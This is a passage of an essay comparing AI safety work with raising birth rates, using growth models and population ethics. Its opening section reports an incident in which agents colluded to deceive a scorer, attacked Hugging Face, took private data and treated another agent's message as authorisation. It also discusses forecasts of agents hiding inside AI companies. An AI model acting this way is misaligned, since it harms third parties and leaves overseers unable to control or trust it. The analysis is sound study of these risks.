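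The agents kept trying. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The agents quickly found a general way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them worked together to deceive the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

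They gained control of some Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Later, agents got administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade.

This was a failure of alignment as well as a security breach, because some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One stopped because the system it was about to attack was not its assigned target. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, in which complex forms of cheating had become more common and had earned rewards. This training had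 unintentionally made it more likely that a model would attack a third party's servers to pass a test.

OpenAI's procedures failed too. One team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what the message board meant. OpenAI also ran the tests without its usual safeguards. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public product reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

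If this is right, it is encouraging, because fairly ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack. But no outsider has confirmed it. Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the inquiry did not cover how well the safeguards worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. They found that the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of transcripts, in small and obvious tests meant to fool the scorer. These agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

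Observers disagree about how alarming the incident is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Those copies could then draw in newer models and gradually take over the company's work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, was calmer, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

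Both may be right, because an agent with no intent to harm anyone can still do great damage if it puts too much weight on finishing its task. The attack is strong evidence that a leading company couldn't reliably keep its models within their instructions, but much weaker evidence that such models could take over, since the agents got in one another's way, had no lasting plan and misunderstood the test they were trying to beat. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

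### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other respondents answered differently worded versions of the question, and every version had a median of 5% or 10%, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. The organisers of a Harvard event about this risk asked their audience a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. They attribute much of the difference to who chose to attend.

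Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and warns that people define the catastrophe differently. Sources also report different figures for the same person. The same list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

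Hinton was responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and had just put the risk above 10% within a decade. Financial Express reports that Hubinger was speaking for himself and considers the risk from today's models low. He also said that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. (A team has even put the survey question to 241 language models, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). But language models learn from what people write, so their agreement adds little.)

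The disagreement has large consequences for the comparison with births. Removing a hundredth of a risk r raises V, the expected value of the future, by r/(1 − r) hundredths, and the last column shows the lasting rise in births that would match it:

| Assumed risk of AI catastrophe | Gain in V from removing a hundredth of it | Extra births a year needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% (LeCun) | under 0.0001% | under 130 |
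| 5% (survey median) | 0.05% | 70,000 |
| 16.2% (survey mean) | 0.19% | 260,000 |
| 50% (highest figure reported for Hinton) | 1% | 1.3 million |

Someone who shares LeCun's view should think that even a very modest birth policy beats a successful alignment programme, provided the policy's effects last. Someone unsure whom to believe should use an estimate closer to the mean than the median, because a small chance that the pessimists are right adds a lot to the expected loss. But the mean gives all 1,321 answers equal weight, which is only one way to combine them, and the respondents are experts in building AI who may not be good at forecasting its effects on society.

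Forecasters have also estimated the risk of smaller disasters, and these forecasts will be easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave a 70% chance. Such a disaster would be far from existential, and it might make a larger one less likely if it led governments to act. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey already favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

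### Where the argument is weakest

Funding work on an enormous risk does no good if nobody can reduce it. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan for superintelligence could mean that the field badly needs money, or that money won't help. Supporters can reply that OpenAI's tests after the attack suggest that safeguards change how current models behave, and that a programme doesn't need to solve alignment to be worthwhile. If the risk is 16.2%, cutting it by a hundredth of a percentage point does as much good as about 16,000 extra births a year in perpetuity. That reduction is small, but a funder would still need some reason to think a given grant would achieve it. Neither Bostrom's argument nor MacAskill's provides one, and safeguards that work on today's models may fail on systems that understand those safeguards better than the people who designed them.

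Progress on alignment could make the misuse of power worse, because a dictator gains more from AI that reliably obeys than from AI that might turn on its owner. This is why the position needs governance as well as alignment, and why MacAskill lists human concentration of power as a separate area of work. The position is also less unified than it sounds, because preventing another attack like July's does not limit what a government can do with the same models. A donor who gives to "AI safety" may be paying for only one of the two. Counting both dangers in the stakes but funding work on only one exaggerates what the money achieves.

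Some experts dispute the premise that AI will gain decisive influence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that claims of doom can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could wipe people out with a virus. He says that making one depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that a single mistake ruins it.

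Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replies that a much smarter system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it might use an automated laboratory. These replies show that a system could overcome the physical obstacles, but not that it would, and Xing is right that designing a pathogen is only part of the work. Xing's objection has less force against a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over companies and armies because the machines run them better. That route would not require a virus, though it would also give people more time to notice and reverse course.

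Khlaaf's demand for testable claims is fair, and it applies equally to projections of births in 2345. Some forecasts of steps towards an AI takeover can be checked soon. Cotra predicts that agents will be able to hide inside an AI company by around the end of February 2027, although outsiders might not be able to tell whether she was right if the agents hid well enough.

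## Whether more people make lives better

Economists call an idea non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Any number of farmers can use crop rotation at once, unlike a tractor. If a larger population finds more ideas, and everyone can use all of them, output per person should rise with the number of people. This scale effect is the main reason for describing people as the source of progress as well as its beneficiaries. In the formula V = p × N × q, births would then raise the average quality of life, q, as well as the number of lives, N.

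The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked on this argument since the 1990s. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reduces it to two equations:

Y = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Y is total output, N the number of people and A the stock of ideas. Dividing the first equation by N gives output per person as A^σ, so each person's income depends on the whole stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. In the second equation, α measures how productive research is. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress in a year. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much because they partly hinder one another. A positive β means ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones assumes that everyone discovers a little while working, whereas other versions multiply N by the share of people who do research.

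If the population grows at a steady rate, so do living standards. If it is constant, they still rise without limit, but more and more slowly. If it shrinks by a fraction η every year, research shrinks too, and all the discoveries still to come add up to a finite amount. With σ set to 1, income per person then levels off at

y* = y₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where y₀ is income today and g its current growth rate. Using values of β and λ estimated from past research, and setting both g and η at 1%, Jones finds that income would stop rising 60–90% above today's level. In an older type of model, where ideas don't get harder to find, it would reach 2.7 times today's level.

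Spears and Geruso project a slower population decline, about 0.74% a year, at a fertility rate of 1.66, which puts the income ceiling about 70–115% above today's level. So the end of growth in Jones's title means stagnation at an income most people would be glad to reach. It is alarming in comparison with a growing population, whose incomes would have no ceiling. Jones also models couples choosing how many children to have, and finds that even an ideal planner can get stuck with a shrinking population if society waits too long to change course.

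A smaller population could do more research for a while if more of its members became researchers. In another abstract, quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from inventing. The same blog gives an estimate that temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the US since the 1950s. The other 0.3 points come from lasting sources, which in Jones's models means population growth. More people also have to share the same land and minerals. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh this against faster innovation and find that a slightly larger population would probably still have slightly higher incomes in the long run.

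### The same history at a different speed

Kevin Kuruc, one of the two economists behind that estimate, doesn't think it shows that more people make lives better. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024), he accepts that a larger population would be richer at any given date. But living standards belong to people rather than dates, and a larger population also brings people into the world faster.

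His argument needs only Jones's second equation with λ at 1. Progress per year is then α × N × A^(1−β). Let i be the number of person-years that people have lived so far, which grows by N each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives progress per person-year:

dA/di = α × A^(1−β)

The level of technology that someone enjoys depends on how many person-years came before, regardless of the population size, N. Kuruc quotes the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he wouldn't halve the population throughout history for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving it would delay someone like Mozart but also halve the number of people living in each of the years without him, so the same number of people would live without his music either way.

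The slides *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2023) give a small example. For simplicity, each person lives for one year. Living standards are low until people have lived a total of 100,000 person-years, after which some invention makes them high. A population of 100 reaches that total in 1,000 years, and a population of 500 reaches it in 200. In both histories, the first 100,000 people are poor and person 100,001 is well off. She is born 800 years earlier in the larger population, but her life is no better.

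Longer lives change who benefits from the invention, but not the total benefit. Suppose 20 billion people will ever live, each for a century, and the invention takes a trillion person-years. If half live in one century and half in the next, it arrives just as the first generation dies. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years, halfway through everyone's life. In both cases people spend a trillion person-years without it and a trillion with it, but in the second everyone has 50 years of each. A planner who cares about equality might therefore prefer the second case, as might one who wants good things to happen sooner.

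Kuruc compares whole histories, and people alive now would still gain from faster progress. A 30-year-old today would see more inventions in her lifetime if the next generation were larger. Over the whole of history, her gain is offset because more people live through the years before each invention. Someone who cares mainly about existing people and their children has no reason to count that offset, so the standard argument still applies for them. Someone who cares about all future lives equally should accept the offset, at least as long as the model holds.

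The same reasoning changes what Jones's stagnation means. If a population shrinks by 1% a year forever, the person-years still to be lived total only about 100 times its starting size. The nth person has the same technology whether the population is shrinking or growing. Growth stops because people run out, so the loss is the lives that never happen, and counting stagnation as a further loss would count the same loss twice.

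### Duplication and forgetting

Kuruc tests the result by relaxing its assumptions. Larger markets might draw a larger share of people into research, since there is little incentive to seek a cure for a disease with few patients. But in his model, a larger market also makes ordinary work more valuable, because firms need workers to turn a patent into products. The two effects cancel, so the share in research depends only on how readily buyers substitute one product for another.

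He allows that a growing population may still devote more effort to research than a constant one, because a patent earns its return from future sales. He treats this as irrelevant to choosing between two stable population sizes. It is more relevant to the present dispute, where one option is a population that keeps shrinking, and it implies a disadvantage of depopulation that his main result leaves out.

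A value of λ other than 1 matters more. Researchers who are alive at the same time may solve the same problem twice, which pushes λ below 1, or help one another, which pushes it above 1. Studies of long-run growth more often assume duplication, and often set λ to 0.75. In the small example, 500 people would then make 3.3 times as much progress each year as 100 people, not five times as much. The 500 would need 299 years to reach the invention and would live about 150,000 person-years without it instead of 100,000. On this assumption, a larger population makes the average life somewhat worse.

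Kuruc knows of no strong evidence about whether duplication outweighs collaboration at today's population. He suspects that collaboration matters more when there are few people and duplication when there are many. If so, shrinking from ten billion to five might not make the average life worse and might even make it better, while shrinking from 50 million to 25 million would make it worse. Geruso and Spears worry most about small populations, so this pattern would support their concern about the later part of the decline.

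Loss of knowledge strengthens the case for a larger population at any size. If a fixed fraction of knowledge disappears each year, people are better off being born soon after their predecessors made their discoveries. The hundred-thousandth person-year falls in year 1,000 for the small population and in year 200 for the large one. At a loss of 0.1% a year, the small population would have forgotten 63% of its accumulated knowledge by then, and the large one 18%.

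Losses like this have happened. Jones mentions that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and that the small population of Flinders Island died out. But few economists have studied how fast a modern world loses knowledge, and most growth models set the rate at zero. Kuruc's simulations combine knowledge loss with duplication at λ = 0.75. In them, larger populations make each life worse if the world loses 0.1% of its knowledge a year and better if it loses 0.3%. Nobody can currently tell which rate is closer to the truth, so his best guess is that population size has no effect on how good each life is.

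### External and self-made risk

Even if more people don't improve the average life at a given place in the order, they can still do good by extending the order. Whether they do depends on what eventually ends the order. An external risk, such as an asteroid, arrives at a date that human progress does not change, while a self-made risk arrives with the technology that causes it.

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in year 500 of Kuruc's example. By then, the population of 100 will have lived 50,000 person-years, all of them poor. The population of 500 will have lived 250,000, the last 150,000 of them well off. The larger population has more lives and a higher average standard of living, even though nobody who would live in both histories is better off.

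Kuruc models artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) as an invention that makes people rich but kills them soon afterwards. Both populations then get 100,000 person-years, and the larger one just gets through them faster. The comparison is the same if the invention only gives everyone the means to build a terrible weapon. If one person in 100,000 would use it, both populations can expect another 100,000 person-years after the invention before dying out.

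Kuruc goes through more cases. With λ at 1 and no forgetting, a larger population has these effects:

| What ends humanity | People who ever live | Average living standard |
|---|---|---|
| An external event | more | higher |
| A dangerous technology | same | same |
| A small risk attached to each person-year | same | same |
| Dangers that better technology reduces | more | higher |
| Too many people alive at once | uncertain | uncertain |
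| Fertility staying below replacement | more | higher |

Even when overcrowding raises the yearly risk of disaster, a smaller population does better only if the risk rises more than in proportion to numbers. If doubling the population raises the risk by half, for example, more people live in total before disaster strikes. With dangerous technology, if researchers benefit greatly from working together, a larger population reaches the danger after fewer person-years, so fewer people ever live.

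Kuruc thinks the second and third rows are the most plausible single models, which would make population size almost irrelevant. But he concludes that a larger population probably increases the expected number of people who ever live, because several other cases favour a larger one. He wrote in the slides that he remains "confused about all of this".

The slides also give a formula for the value of adding one person:

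expected value = p(external) × u(last)

The first term is the probability that an external event ever ends humanity, and the second is the wellbeing of the last person to live. The last person's wellbeing matters, rather than the new person's, because a person added today pushes everyone after her one place back in the order. Each place keeps the same technology, and the only new place is at the end, filled by someone who would otherwise not have lived before an asteroid or other external event ended humanity. If humanity causes its own end, the extra person brings that end forward by one life and nothing is gained.

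In this formula, p(external) covers all of time, so forecasts for this century alone can understate the value of a birth. Kuruc cites forecasts of extinction by 2100 in which expert forecasters put the total risk at 1% and specialists at 6%, with natural causes accounting for only 0.004 percentage points in each case. If p(external) were equal to natural causes' share of that risk, adding a person would be worth between 1/250 and 1/1,500 of the last person's wellbeing. But if humanity survives the self-made dangers of the next few centuries and then becomes safe from itself, something external will end it eventually. The probability of an external end would then be roughly the probability of surviving the dangerous period, perhaps well over half. AI safety work would also raise the value of each birth, by making it more likely that an external event such as an asteroid, rather than a human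 invention, determines how many people ever live.

### Whether growth buys safety

Kuruc's neutral result for self-made risk holds only if danger increases in step with the number of people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes instead that each level of technology carries a certain risk per year. On this view, nuclear weapons threaten the world for as long as they exist without adequate safeguards. Philip Trammell, an economist, wrote the Forethought essay with MacAskill, and Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm called Situational Awareness.

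Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the risk over all future years. Adding it up by level of technology instead of by year gives

X = ∫ δ(A) × (years spent per unit of progress at A) dA

Moving through every level twice as fast halves the time spent at each, and so halves X. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and moving faster usually cannot make things worse. Staying forever at any level with some risk eventually leads to catastrophe, even if the yearly risk is tiny.

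This doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose that societies give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. A society that is still poor accepts dangerous technology as it comes, so risk rises before it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution.

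In a simulation where the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks around 2049, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten risky years.

Their model covers technology in general, but Jones's equation can be used to apply it to births. With λ at 1, a population that is permanently 1% larger moves through each level of technology 1% faster. The sum of future risk, X, is 0.43 in their simulation, so it falls by about 0.0043, and the probability of survival rises by 0.43%. In the formula V = p × N × q, this would add 0.43% to the 1% gain from the additional lives. If the danger grows in proportion to the number of people, as in Kuruc's example of the terrible weapon, this gain in survival disappears. The two papers differ over whether the main dangers depend on the number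 of years or the number of people, and there are probably some of each.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism also depends on how fast technology grows. With their simulation's settings, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. In Jones's model with a constant population and β at 3, technology grows roughly as the cube root of time, which is far too slow. Together, the two models imply that returning to replacement fertility wouldn't save humanity, and that only an ever larger population or some other source of research would. That implication is a reason to doubt the exact settings, but it also shows that a stable population contributes little if the safety argument relies on exponential growth.

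Some assumptions about policy are optimistic too. Even ideal policy can't prevent catastrophe unless the value society places on extra consumption falls faster than a definite rate as society gets richer. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that the philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version because it made consumption the source of danger, when technology is the more plausible one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology raises risk directly, answers him. But it still assumes a planner who sees the danger and acts on it. OpenAI's failure to understand the message board its agents were using shows that a rich organisation can afford safety and still miss the danger.

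The argument applies least well to the risk that worries most people who put AI first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger that comes from introducing a technology, rather than from living with it, transition risk. Faster progress doesn't change the total transition risk if the risk from each invention doesn't depend on when it arrives, but it raises the total if inventions are more dangerous when they come close together. It is also better to speed up vaccines and slow down methods of making pathogens than to speed up both.

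In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, treats this as an argument against pausing and says that risk "is outrun". But it also quotes a passage from the paper acknowledging that faster growth can increase transition risk. Technological growth can remain positive even if AI development slows, so the paper gives less support to an AI race than the newsletter suggests.

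### When machines do the research

All of this assumes that people do the discovering. Suppose now that AI systems do research too, and measure their effort, M, by the number of people who would accomplish as much. If machines can do everything human researchers do, the second equation becomes

growth rate of A = α × (N + M)^λ × A^(−β)

Adding 1% to the population then adds only N/(N + M)% to research effort. When machines do half the work, the effect of human numbers on progress is half as large, and when they do 99%, it is a hundredth as large. The effect shrinks gradually and becomes negligible once M is many times N.

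The result in Kuruc's example changes if machines do as much research as 400 people, whatever the size of the population. A population of 100 now reaches the invention in 200 years, after living 20,000 person-years without it. A population of 500 reaches it in 111 years, after about 56,000 person-years. The larger population still gets there sooner, but more of its members live too early to benefit. A larger population now makes the average life worse instead of leaving it unchanged, because people are born faster but machine research doesn't speed up.

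If the invention then kills everyone, the comparison reverses, because the small population has lived 20,000 person-years in total and the large one 56,000. Kuruc makes this point about models in which population has little effect on ideas: the less population affects when dangerous technology arrives, the more lives a larger population adds before then. AI systems that do research therefore weaken the progress-based case for more births, but they may strengthen the case based on the number of lives, for those who think additional lives are good in themselves.

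Whether machines can replace people this completely is uncertain. They may do some steps of research very well and others badly. A more general formula allows for this:

R = (a × N^r + b × M^r)^(1/r)

R is total research effort, a and b are weights, and r measures how easily machines and people can substitute for each other. When r = 1, the formula is a weighted version of the simple sum. If r is above zero, the human share of research shrinks towards zero as machines multiply. If r is below zero, research needs both, and the number of people becomes the limit again when machines are abundant. For example, a laboratory with a million machine assistants and only ten people able to check their results could work only as fast as those ten people could check.

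In between, at r = 0, people and machines each keep a fixed share of the work. If machines have a share m and their effort grows at a rate μ while the population shrinks at a rate η, total research effort grows whenever

m × μ > (1 − m) × η

If the population shrinks by 1% a year and machine effort grows by 5%, machines need a share of only one-sixth to keep research growing. Jones's stagnation would not occur as long as their number kept growing. A shrinking economy might not be able to keep building more machines for centuries unless machines also took over most of the work of making them. But the result suggests that even partial automation could offset a lot of depopulation.

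Machine effort has recently grown much faster than 5%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If machines did 1% as much research as people and their effort grew at that rate, they would catch up in a little over five years. But spending is a poor measure of research because much of the computing serves customers. Such a growth rate also can't last.

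AI already does some of the research on AI. In one small example, the people investigating the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents, though they considered them often unreliable. The agents they were studying were just as uneven, and solved a real technical problem while misunderstanding the test it was part of. Both cases are consistent with AI doing a growing share of the work while people supply the judgement. We can't tell from one investigation how large that share is across the field, or how long people will be needed.

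Pachocki forecasts that AI systems may soon improve one another. If he is right, r would rise and the number of people would matter much less. If he is wrong, and some part of research always requires a person, population size could matter again. Even then, a shrinking population might have enough people for that work for a long time. At a fertility rate of 1.66, a fourfold increase in the share of people doing research would make up for about 190 years of decline. Such an increase would be easier if machines took over other jobs.

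AI's effects on those other jobs are similarly uncertain. Yango's model treats AI as capital that replaces workers in some tasks but makes workers as a whole more productive. Better AI then raises wages, and it slightly raises fertility because people can afford more children. Wages fall instead if AI can replace workers much more easily than most estimates suggest. Yango finds this reassuring, but estimates based on robots and earlier software may not apply to AI that can do a whole job.

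If it can, fewer people could mean higher incomes. If there were nine machine workers for every person, each producing as much as a person does, halving the population and keeping the machines would raise output per person by 90%. Incomes would rise generally only if everyone got a share of what the machines produce. With only human workers, halving the workforce would roughly halve output and leave each person no richer. In the machine economy, most people's incomes would depend far more on how output is shared than on the birth rate, and that sharing would depend on who owns the machines and what governments require of the owners.

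## Whether additional lives count

If Kuruc is right that population size has little effect on how good each life is, most of the value of additional births must come from the additional lives themselves. Whether they have such value is a question for population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people ever live. *Population Ethics*, an article in an online guide to utilitarianism, covers five families of views. The total, average, critical-level and person-affecting views give clearly different advice to someone choosing between births and AI. (Variable-value theories, the remaining family, resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large.)

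### Totals and averages

On the total view, an additional good life makes the world better, whoever lives it. Geruso and Spears defend this by imagining that half the people you know and love had never existed. You wouldn't miss them, because you would never have met them, but they argue that anyone who could compare the two worlds would prefer the one with these people in it. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning implies we should all regret not having twice as many friends, which few of us do.

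Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, summarize a more formal argument that the total view follows from three principles, given some technical conditions. The first is that an outcome is better if it is better for some members of a fixed population and worse for none. The second is that inequality is not good in itself. The third is that adding a person who values living doesn't make things worse if everyone else stays as they were.

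Similar principles lead to a result that most people dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the steps, illustrated here with numbers. A world starts with ten billion people whose wellbeing is 100 each. Adding ten billion more at 50 harms nobody. A world of 20 billion people who are all at 80 has a higher average than this expanded world (80 against 75) and no inequality, so it seems better. If so, it is also better than the original world of ten billion at 100. If the steps are repeated often enough, an enormous population with lives barely worth living comes out best of all.

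Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite proofs that avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up at least one highly plausible principle. Spears has a stake in the total view, but that doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. Adhami and colleagues mention 29 philosophers and economists who think the conclusion is no reason to reject the total view.

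The Repugnant Conclusion is a smaller problem for the case for births than for Bostrom's argument. A choice between two billion and ten billion people with decent lives is very different from one involving a vast population of barely happy people. Adhami and colleagues say their calculations need the total view to hold only locally, for populations like those that have existed. Bostrom's argument, with its 10³⁸ minds, depends on the total view holding at sizes where nobody's intuitions are reliable. Someone who trusts the total view only for familiar populations can therefore count births in full and still distrust the largest numbers used to argue for prioritizing AI.

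The average view ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On this view, the first step of the argument above fails, because adding people at 50 lowers the average. But an encyclopedia entry, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), describes an even stranger implication. The average view ranks a world of millions of people above a world whose one inhabitant suffers constant torture, even if the millions have lives that are only slightly less terrible.

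Suppose P people have lived so far, with average wellbeing x, and preventing extinction would add F more, with average wellbeing y. The average over all time then changes by

F/(P + F) × (y − x)

If we judge outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, survival is good only if future lives are better on average than past ones. The gain can never exceed the difference between the future average and the past average, y − x, however many people follow. Since 120 billion people have already been born, a future of a trillion lives would achieve 89% of the maximum gain, and going on to a quadrillion would add little.

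On the average view, whether an additional birth makes the world better depends on how the AI transition goes. A child born next year will probably have a better life than most people in history, which raises the average so far. But if the transition leads to a long and very good future, an ordinary life in the 2030s will be below the eventual average, and adding one will make the world very slightly worse.

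### Thresholds and persons

Critical-level views measure a life's value from a threshold c instead of from zero. Their attraction is that barely good lives, however numerous, can't outweigh excellent ones. Parfit (2016) objects that a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion remains, because enough lives just above c can still outweigh a smaller number of very good ones. These views also count a life between zero and c as a loss, even if the person living it is glad to be alive.

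A threshold raises the value of improving lives relative to births and survival, by the same factor for both. In the formula p × N × (q − c), a 1% rise in p or N still raises the total by 1%, but a 1% rise in q raises it by q/(q − c) per cent. If q is 10, that is 2% when c is 5 and 5% when c is 8.

People who hold person-affecting views deny that we have any reason to create a happy person for that person's own sake. They argue that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that nobody is worse off for never having been conceived. *Population Ethics Without Axiology* presents a version in which people may choose to reserve nearly all their concern for those who exist or certainly will, and follow only a minimal standard of decency towards those they might create.

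Person-affecting views, which judge an outcome by whether it is better or worse for particular people, face the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations it produces different individuals. If the policy leaves those people badly off, it hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. This makes it hard to say that wrecking the world of 2200 would be wrong because of what it does to the people of 2200. Wider versions of the view avoid the problem by comparing each person with a different person who would have existed in their place, but their defenders then have to explain why leaving a place unfilled doesn't count.

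The four views have these verdicts, leaving aside what additional people do for others:

| View | More births now | Preventing extinction | Improving a future that will happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Good if the new lives are worth living | Good if future lives are worth living overall, and better the more there are | Good, and better the more people it reaches |
| Average | Good only if the new lives beat the average of all lives, past and future | Good if future lives beat past ones, with little added by huge numbers | Good |
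| Critical-level | Good only if the new lives exceed the threshold | Good only if future lives exceed the threshold on average | Good, and worth more relative to numbers than on the total view |
| Person-affecting | No value in itself | Good for people now alive | Good for people who will exist anyway, disputed for later generations |

### What remains if additional lives don't count

If additional lives have no weight, there is no direct case for more births, and most of the case against extinction is lost too. If humanity would otherwise have 20 trillion more lives, as in the earlier example of a small population lasting a million years, people now alive account for only about 0.04% of the lives extinction would end or prevent.

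But that small fraction is 8.3 billion people. Cutting the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade by one percentage point prevents about 83 million expected deaths, which saves 3.3 billion years of life if each person has 40 years left. On the total view, when the risk is 20%, a one-point cut is worth as much as 1.7 million extra births a year. On a person-affecting view, those births have no value of their own, while the 83 million expected deaths count in full.

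The case for preventing bad futures also holds, though less securely. Parfit argues that anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion by denying that outcomes can be impersonally better or worse must also say that a world where everyone's life is full of suffering is no worse than one where everyone's life is very good. He calls this another repugnant conclusion. Many defenders of person-affecting views avoid it by treating miserable lives as bad without treating happy ones as good. On that view, preventing a permanent tyranny is still valuable even if all its victims would be born centuries from now.

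The person-affecting case for AI safety is strongest when the danger is near, because hardly anyone alive today would live to suffer a catastrophe a century from now.

### How much of past progress was more people

Adhami and colleagues estimate how much the choice between totals and averages changes the history of economic growth. They measure welfare in a given year as N × u(c), the number of people times the wellbeing each gets from consumption c. Its growth, expressed as the consumption growth that would have been equally good, is

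welfare growth = v × population growth + growth of consumption per person

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006, they start from the $7.4 million that the Environmental Protection Agency uses for a statistical life, a figure based on the extra pay people want for riskier jobs. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times consumption per person of $38,000. For other places and years, they assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, which makes v smaller where people are poorer.

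Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 6.2% a year. Population growth contributed 4.1 percentage points, about two-thirds of the total, and consumption growth contributed 2.1. When countries are weighted by population, which gives China a large role, population growth's share is 51%.

| Country | Consumption growth per person | Population growth | Average v | Welfare growth | Share from population |
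|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% | 79% |
| South Africa | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.1 | 7.8% | 82% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% | 66% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% | 34% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% | 34% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 4.4% | 44% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% | 22% |

Japan in the 2010s is a mild example of depopulation. Consumption per person rose by 0.4% a year, but total welfare fell by 0.3% because the population shrank by 0.15% a year. In the long-run projection with a fertility rate of 1.66, the population shrinks by 0.74% a year. With v at 5, consumption per person would have to grow by 3.7% a year to keep total welfare level. On the average view, any growth in consumption per person would be an improvement.

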